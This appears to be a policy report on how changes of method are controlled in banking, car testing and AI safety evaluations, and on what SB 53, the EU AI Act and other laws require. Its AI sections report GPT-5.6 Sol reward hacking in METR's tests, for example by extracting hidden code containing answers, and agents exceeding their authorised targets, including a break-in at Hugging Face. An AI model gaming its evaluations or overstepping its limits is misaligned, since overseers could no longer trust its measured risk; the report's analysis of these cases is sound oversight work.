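| A smaller fall, or a rise, if the change is not on the regulation's lists | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

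Suppose a bank's total is €100 billion, including €10 billion from its mortgage model. If a new version of the model gives €9.3 billion, the mortgage figure falls by 7% and the total by 0.7%, so the bank must give two months' notice. If the new version instead gives €8.4 billion, the mortgage figure falls by 16% and the bank needs permission. At the basic capital requirement of 8%, that larger fall would reduce the capital the bank needs by €128 million.

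The total matters because a small percentage of a large portfolio is a lot of money. If the mortgage model accounted for €30 billion, a 6% fall would reduce the total by €1.8 billion. That is more than 1.5% of the total, so the bank would need permission.

To work out the percentage, the bank applies the old and new models to the same loans at the same date. Under the regulation, the result of this parallel run helps determine who must approve the change. Section 50.59, by contrast, requires no comparison when a licensee switches to a method that the NRC has already approved for that use.

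Banks may not split one change into several smaller ones to stay under a threshold, and if in doubt they must choose the stricter category. Small, separate changes can still add up, since a bank that makes a 4% reduction every year never reaches the 5% threshold. Unlike section 50.46, the credit thresholds count only reductions, because they are meant to catch changes that lower the capital a bank must hold.

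### Mitsubishi Motors and the wrong road test

Carmakers measure fuel economy indoors, with the car's wheels on rollers. The rollers have to imitate the drag of the air and the tyres on a real road, so the maker first measures this "road resistance" on a track. In Japan, the maker then gave the figure to the official testers, who used it to set the rollers. If the figure was too low, the official test understated the car's fuel use, even though the testers had done it properly.

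The legally required method was to let the car coast in neutral and time how long it took to slow down. Resistance is the car's mass multiplied by its deceleration. If a 900 kg car takes 12.5 seconds to slow by 10 km/h, the resistance is about 200 newtons. If someone records 14.7 seconds instead, the calculated resistance falls to about 170 newtons, or 15% less.

Mitsubishi Motors had used a different coasting test since 1991, starting from a higher speed and recording the car's deceleration at short intervals. Its engineers then worked backwards from the results to calculate the coasting times required on the official form. These calculated times appeared on the form as if they had been measured.

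Mitsubishi told the transport ministry in April 2016 that it had compared the two methods in 2001 and found that they differed by at most 2.3%. The outside investigators Mitsubishi appointed reported in August 2016 that a new employee had suggested switching to the legal method in 2005, without success. A test manual from 2007 called for the legal method, but engineers kept using the other one.

The 2.3% difference is fairly small, and the test was decent, although Mitsubishi had no permission to use it. But for some models the company also picked the most favourable data or calculated resistance figures without testing the car. The pressure was greatest on its eK minicars, where managers raised the fuel economy target several times during development, from 26.4 to 29.2 km per litre.

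Nissan, which sold minicars that Mitsubishi built, exposed the problem. While working on their successors, it measured the current cars' resistance and got figures that didn't match Mitsubishi's. The ministry had been using Mitsubishi's figures to set the rollers for 25 years. On 20 April 2016, Mitsubishi admitted falsifying the figures for 625,000 minicars, most of them sold by Nissan.

When the ministry had the minicars retested, their fuel economy was on average 11% worse than advertised, and up to 16% worse. It later tested nine other Mitsubishi models, and eight fell short. The ministry also found that Mitsubishi had again selected favourable measurements when it retested its cars after the scandal broke, much as Chubu's misconduct continued after the NRA began asking questions.

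Mitsubishi had broken the test procedure in Japan's rules for approving vehicle types. The largest official penalty came from a different regulator, the Consumer Affairs Agency, which in January 2017 ordered the company to pay about 480 million yen for misleading advertising, or less than 800 yen for each of the 625,000 minicars. Lost sales and compensation to customers cost far more, and Nissan bought a controlling 34% stake in the weakened company. The ministry also began sending officials to check carmakers' resistance tests.

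### JPMorgan's halved risk figure

An investment office at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The bank measured the office's risk by "value at risk", the daily loss that the office should exceed on only one trading day in twenty.

In January 2012 the office's value at risk exceeded its $95 million limit and helped push the whole bank over its own. Staff had been developing a new model, partly because they believed the old one overstated the risk. The bank began using it at the end of the month, and the office's figure fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the 2013 inquiry by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The trades were the same, but the office was now $29 million under its limit and could add more.

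JPMorgan's own task force, which also reported in 2013, found a mistake in the new model. Someone ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. To measure how much a price had moved, one spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum.

| A value moves from 100 to 110 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 10 ÷ 105 | 9.5% |
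| As the spreadsheet did it | 10 ÷ 210 | 4.8% |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every movement came out half as large as it should have. The task force thought this had probably lowered the value at risk. The bank's model reviewers had noticed that the manual process was prone to error but approved the model anyway.

On 13 April 2012, JPMorgan told investors that its Chief Investment Office's average value at risk for the first quarter was $67 million, but didn't mention that it had changed the model. By then the office's losses were growing and journalists were reporting on the size of its trades. On 10 May the bank announced that it had gone back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The trades had lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

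The change was less of a secret from the bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC had received routine reports in January that mentioned the breach and a new model that would reduce the figure. The Senate subcommittee found that the OCC didn't follow up on the reports at the time. A nuclear regulator that receives hundreds of short summaries of changes could easily make the same mistake. The notice might have been harder to overlook if JPMorgan had needed the OCC's permission for any change that halved a risk figure.

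JPMorgan should also have told investors about the change under another rule, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It requires companies to explain material changes to the models behind their published market-risk figures and to provide figures that readers can compare. If JPMorgan had published $67 million and $129 million side by side in April, the effect of the new model would have been obvious.

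In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators, and admitted breaking American securities law. The penalties covered much more than the model. The SEC mainly faulted the bank for poor controls over how traders valued their positions, and its managers for not telling the board's audit committee what they knew. The OCC did criticise how the bank managed its models. It is therefore impossible to say what the unannounced change of model would have cost JPMorgan if the trades had made money.

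## How do AI developers change their safety evaluations, and what do they disclose?

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or doing AI research without human help. Most large developers publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they test their most capable models for severe risks and how they respond to the results. They also publish a system card with each model, which includes its safety results. An evaluation is mostly software, so a developer can change its method in an afternoon. Developers seldom need anyone's permission to do this, and they decide what to tell outsiders, apart from some recent legal duties to disclose. Independent organisations run some of the best-known tests and also change their methods.

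### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into computers by giving it 50 tasks. The developer's framework calls for extra protections if the model completes 40% of them. The model completes 18, or 36%.

That figure depends on several choices besides the tasks. The evaluation harness is the software that passes each task to the model, gives it tools and determines what it can remember between steps. The budget limits how much time or how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model may use. The table shows how changing one part at a time could alter this invented result.

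| Part of the method | What the developer did | A possible change | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Used 50 tasks | Removes 6 faulty tasks, none of which the model completed | 18 of 44, or 41% |
| Evaluation harness | Let the model keep short notes between steps | Lets it keep all its earlier reasoning | 27 of 50, or 54% |
| Budget | Allowed 1 million tokens per task | Allows 10 million | 22 of 50, or 44% |
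| Scoring rule | Counted cheating as failure | Counts 4 cheating runs as successes | 22 of 50, or 44% |
| Model version | Tested the version it will release | Tests one from earlier in training | 14 of 50, or 28% |
| Threshold | Set it at 40% | Raises it to 50% | Still 36%, but the margin grows from 4 points to 14 |
| Who judges | Had its own staff rule on unclear runs | Brings in outside reviewers, who accept 2 runs that staff rejected | 20 of 50, or 40% |

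In a safety evaluation like this one, the higher score is the conservative result in the NRC's sense, because it is closer to the limit. But developers also advertise high scores as proof that their models are good, so the same company can want a high score for its launch announcement and a low one for its safety assessment.

### Three ways to count cheating

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different estimates from the same runs.

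| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, which is its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The scoring rule mattered so much partly because the cheating affected long tasks, which are scarce and largely determine a strong model's horizon. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative tasks.

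Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting the run as a success treats finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work. METR already had a standard rule, so it could not pick the figure it preferred after seeing all three, but it considered none of the figures a robust measurement.

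METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the evaluation's main measurement. Readers can tell this only because METR explained its reasoning.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. According to METR, both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

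### A correction to METR's curve

METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, then:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length *t* equals its horizon *h*. If the horizon is 12 hours, the model should complete about 82% of one-hour tasks when the steepness is 0.6 and about 92% when it is 1.

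Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a term that penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR (2026) explained the mistake in a post and reported that fixing it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction affected older models less, and the error had tended to reduce the horizons of the weakest ones.

A shallow curve can inflate a strong model's horizon because few tasks are long enough to show where its success rate drops. METR demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by altering the data so that the model appeared to succeed on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

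Some defensible choices of method had larger effects than the mistake. Using different curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on those tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

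METR had also expanded its task set in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and announced the change (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Adding long tasks narrowed the uncertainty about recent models, but the growth trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks METR included.

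### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player must work out the rules and goals by experimenting. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports the model's results under two harnesses.

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and could compress long conversations to fit more in. The results also varied with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

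| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

OpenAI had argued for a similar change before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of one game with a harness that retained the model's reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

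ARC Prize considers both harnesses useful. The Standard harness lets readers compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its own developer built for it. Performance with those features matters more for a safety evaluation, because an attacker would use every feature available. A developer that tested for dangerous abilities only with a basic harness could seriously underestimate what users can do with the model.

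Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a score. OpenAI featured the 99.9% score in its launch announcement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web itself, then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. With the Standard harness for both models, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, still a large improvement.

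### Errors in the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level upwards, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected set on 12 June.

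| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 |
| Problems that Epoch corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Problems that Epoch removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems afterwards | 295 | 43 |

These figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* and the page for the earlier version. Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Errors on that scale can make scores greatly understate ability. If the old answer key had been wrong for all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 31 out of 50, or 62%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a marketing firm, reports that all scores rose after the correction but the rankings stayed broadly the same.

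Epoch had made less conspicuous changes before that. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so an older model's score could still reflect the smaller budget. In January 2026 it corrected the wording of one Tier 4 problem and reran that problem only on models that had scored over 10%, so it could have missed a weaker model able to solve the corrected version. Limiting the reruns saved money, and one problem makes little difference to a score, but readers can judge that decision only because Epoch disclosed it.

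### What outsiders could check

METR, ARC Prize and Epoch published enough about these changes for readers to see why a result had changed. METR gave all three figures for Sol side by side, and ARC Prize did the same with the results from the two harnesses. This is close to a parallel run, since readers could see how the result depended on the method without having to trust the tester's choice of method. Epoch gave the new problem set a version number and left the page for the old one online.

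METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists its updates by date, including the March correction, and links to the raw data and analysis code, so anyone with the skill can refit the curves. According to the page, software and staff flag runs for suspected cheating, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and policy, and Epoch publishes its prompt, token limits and code.

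However, outsiders can't repeat most of the tests. Only about 15% of METR's tasks and 12 of Epoch's 338 problems are public, because developers could train their models on published ones. Readers can check METR's arithmetic but have to trust its account of what happened in most of the runs.

Disclosure is also easier for these organisations because they did not build the models. A tester that corrects a score downwards may be embarrassed, but it doesn't lose customers for the model. Testers and developers are not completely separate, however. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also accepted payment from the developer xAI to evaluate its model Grok 4, although Epoch says it kept full editorial control.

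### The Llama 4 version on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. According to the launch text that Willison reproduced, that rating was for an "experimental chat version".

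Meta entered a version of its model in LMArena's rankings that it had adjusted to appeal to human voters and that differed from the version people could download. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the voters' comparisons, adding the downloadable version to its rankings and changing its policies. It wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025).

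In the published comparisons, the experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). AiNews reported that the unmodified Maverick ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But readers could not tell from the label that the result did not apply to the model they could download. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the 1417 rating as a marketing claim and keeps it separate from the results in Meta's model card.

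Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later made a broader accusation. He told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving after disagreements with the company. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, had earlier attributed other people's difficulty in reproducing the results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Meta is known to have used a special version on LMArena, but the evidence that it used the same tactic on other tests is mainly LeCun's account.

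### Two FrontierMath scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model and claimed that it had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Other leading models solved less than 2% at the time, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch published its own results on 18 April, in which the released model solved about 10%.

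Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have reported a higher score for o3 because it used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems, and Epoch used a later set of 290. The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap between the two scores. OpenAI's score of 25% means about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all 180 earlier problems, the same performance would give at least 45 out of 290, or 16%, even if o3 failed every additional problem.

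OpenAI had also changed the o3 model itself. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for real-world use and speed, according to Candid.Technology. ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier version, described the released o3 as a different model.

The two scores came from different models on different problems, possibly with different harnesses and budgets, so the gap between them doesn't establish that OpenAI's original score was false. BusinessGhana pointed out that OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. But most people remembered the 25%, which would have misled someone deciding in April whether to use the released model.

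Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI barred it from revealing the company's involvement in FrontierMath without permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before the o3 demonstration. Even then, it did not explain that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the arrangement, and that Epoch should have communicated with them more openly. The late disclosure deprived readers of information they needed to judge o3's score, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

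### What a result needs beside it

A launch announcement can give a precise figure without enough information to interpret it. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a new evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This wording does not make clear whether Astra was also tested without the safeguards. If Astra was tested with them, the difference in results could reflect the safeguards as well as the change of model.

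The number of attempts matters too. A model that oversteps 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 50 attempts, so a score of 0% is much more reassuring after 1,000 attempts than after 50.

Some decisions are hard to reproduce even with a full description of the tests, because they depend on judgement. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it explained that ruling out one of its capability thresholds had become increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like." Anthropic had promised such reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone. The admission is useful because readers learn that expert judgement has become part of the method. If Anthropic later asks different experts or gives them different instructions,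 the conclusion could change even if the test scores stay the same.

These examples can't show how often system cards omit an important change, because in each case someone disclosed or noticed the change. A system card that described last year's evaluation harness but reported results from a new one would look complete to readers.

### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections as models become more dangerous. One level, ASL-3, includes a security standard meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote listing attackers the standard does not cover. The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

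Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The company described the change to the footnote as a minor revision and recorded it in the policy's changelog. In its account of the launch, Anthropic said it had applied ASL-3 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed those protections.

Critics accused Anthropic of lowering the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. They also objected that "sophisticated insiders" could include any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and that outsiders did not know how many employees had such access. The dates and wording are documented, but the motive is alleged. Anthropic may have been clarifying what it had always intended, or may have found that it could not meet the earlier wording.

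In its log entry, Anthropic disclosed the change but did not state whether its security met both versions of the standard. If it met both, the edit made no practical difference to the launch. If it met only the new one, Anthropic could claim compliance only because of the edit, much as a higher limit could give a nuclear licensee more margin without any change to the plant.

### When the promise changes

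A developer can change how it tests a model or what it has promised to do about the result. Suppose the invented model scores 45%, above its threshold of 40%. A new scoring rule might lower the score to 38%, so the developer would no longer have to act. The developer could also keep the same test and delete the requirement to act. The model would be released with the same protections in both cases, but a reader who followed only the scores would miss the second change.

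Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, of February 2026, mainly changed the company's commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it as the most significant update to the policy so far. Earlier versions specified the protections required at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not provide them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the new version dropped this pledge, a change that did not affect any model's evaluation scores.

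Anthropic's replacement of its safety policy led to a dispute over a promise in the old version. In September 2023 the company committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4, critics complained that the policy still had no full definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Defenders added that the current policy specified the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them.

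Dated policy logs are well suited to catching this kind of change because anyone can compare the full texts of two published versions of a promise. Anthropic's log helps readers find the edits, but the company chooses how to describe them. Someone who read only the label "minor revision" would not learn why critics thought the footnote mattered. An edit to a private harness or scoring script leaves no public record unless the developer publishes one.

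## What does AI law require when an evaluation method changes?

Neither California nor the European Union requires an AI developer to get permission before it changes how it tests a model. California requires large developers to publish a framework and explain material changes to it. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a description of their tests and show it to the EU's AI Office on demand. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, which take effect in January 2027. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

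| | Must the developer write the method down? | Must it disclose a change? | When? | Who can inspect? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only its general approach | If it materially modifies its framework | Within 30 days afterwards | No standing inspector; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, including criteria and metrics | Yes, for updates to frameworks and model reports | By release for a new model; within five business days for most updates | The AI Office and experts it appoints | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
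| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | A new state office; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Largely as in California, from 2028 | Largely as in California, from 2028 | Largely as in California | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | – | An outside auditor, if the company keeps its word | None |

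### California's published frameworks

Governor Newsom signed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that these developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. They choose most of the framework's contents but must follow them once it is published.

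SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the framework must also include the criteria that trigger an update. A developer could therefore commit to updating its framework whenever it changes a scoring rule, but SB 53 doesn't require that.

If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer that makes such a change on 1 March and releases a model on 5 March can wait until 31 March to publish them, when people will have been using the model for 26 days.

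A transparency report is due sooner, by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A summary can satisfy this without describing the evaluation harness. Because the duty depends on a change to the model, SB 53 also doesn't require a new report if a developer retests an already released model with a better harness and its score rises from 36% to 54%.

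According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments removed the public disclosure requirement for risk assessments of models that a developer uses only internally. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty for a violation.

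### Is a new harness a material modification?

DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification". This omission matters most when a developer changes its test but not its framework.

Suppose the developer with 50 hacking tasks and a framework that requires extra protections at 40% usually tests with a harness that lets a model keep all its earlier reasoning. With that harness, its new model would complete 27 tasks, or 54%. Before the test, the developer switches to a harness that keeps only short notes. The model completes 18 tasks, or 36%, and the developer puts it on sale without the extra protections. The framework never mentioned the harness, so its text does not change.

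On one reading, SB 53 does not cover the change, because the developer must publish "the modified framework" and the new document would be identical to the old one. On the other reading, the framework includes more than the published web page. SB 53 defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the written specification of a harness could be one of those protocols. A change that moves a model across a threshold would also be material in the ordinary sense of the word.

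The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the first seems more likely to win in court. To get a penalty, the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that the developer should have known a software setting was part of its published framework. The Attorney General would face the same problem if the developer cut the token budget or changed the scoring rule.

If the framework specified the harness, a developer that changed the harness would have to publish a revised framework or break its own commitment. A vague framework therefore leaves the developer more freedom than a detailed one, just as a nuclear licensee has more freedom when its safety analysis report describes less.

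A change to the threshold is easier to classify. To raise it from 40% to 50%, the developer would have to edit a number in its framework, and few lawyers would call that edit immaterial. Since 1999, American nuclear rules have controlled changes to both limits and calculations, either of which can create a larger margin. SB 53 clearly covers a change to the threshold, but it covers a change to the measurement only if the developer has written the measurement into its framework.

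The ban on misleading statements provides limited protection. If the developer announced that the new model scored 36%, "down from 54% on the same test", that would be false. If it published the 36% score and described the new harness, it would not violate the ban. The case is harder if the developer published only the score, which is true but which readers are likely to compare with older scores. The Attorney General would have to show that leaving out the harness was materially misleading, and the developer could respond that it had acted in good faith.

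### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level.

OpenAI denied violating the law. AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, a summary of the dispute, reports that the company considered the safeguards unnecessary. OpenAI read its framework as requiring them only when a model combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It judged from proxy tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

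The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The group's argument about clarity is a good one, because OpenAI wrote the framework and nobody else could have fixed the wording in time. Contract lawyers often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

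The complaint concerned missing safeguards, and nobody showed that OpenAI had changed a test. But whether the framework required those safeguards depended on how OpenAI read one passage and how it measured autonomy. If a developer replaced its proxy test for autonomy with an easier one, it could reach the same conclusion about a more capable model without changing the framework's text.

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It does not appear to have announced a finding on the complaint since then, so the meanings of "comply with" and "material modification" in SB 53 both remain untested.

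### Auditors in New York, Illinois and California

New York came close to requiring the records that an inspector would need. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Hochul agreed to sign the act in exchange for amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, which has no such requirement, so the amendments seem to have removed it. New York did add an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The act applies from 1 January 2027.

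Illinois went further on inspection by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, a software distributor, the developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

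An auditor with access to two years of test records could easily notice that the harness had changed, but might not be able to object. The audit concerns compliance with the framework, and if the framework doesn't mention the harness, the developer may have fully complied. Illinois's transparency reports don't make up for this. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that a system card can serve as the report, and that the act encourages but doesn't require developers to match the industry's best disclosure practices.

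Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them harmonised enough to form a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the Illinois law is largely similar to the other two. If so, the uncertainty about unpublished changes of method probably applies to all three.

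Two other Californian bills dealt with the people who check AI developers. SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Each body would have had to explain in its application how it would audit developers, which would have taken some control over the method away from them. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

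The White House accord also provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported in September 2026. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Unless it had also broken a law, a company that changed a scoring rule without telling its auditor would face embarrassment at most.

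### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation of its model up to date, including the testing process and the results. For models with systemic risk, an annex to the act requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including their criteria and metrics. A scoring rule is a criterion or a metric. Whether a harness or a budget counts is less clear, though it would be hard to describe a test in detail without them. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

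The developer gives this documentation to the AI Office on request. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers publish their reports. A European regulator can therefore learn much more about a method than a Californian reader can, but outsiders who might spot a discrepancy may never see the documentation.

Most of the detail about changes is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply, or they may comply another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A signatory that updates its framework must add a changelog with the reasons and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It must also give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model.

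The code covers some changes in evaluation methods even when the framework stays the same. A signatory must update its model report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Examples in the code include a development that undermines the validity of earlier evaluations and a material improvement in evaluation methods. The retest that raised a model's score from 36% to 54% would be a strong reason for an update in Europe, but SB 53 would not require a new report. Canada's nuclear regulator has a similar rule for test results that challenge a model it has accepted.

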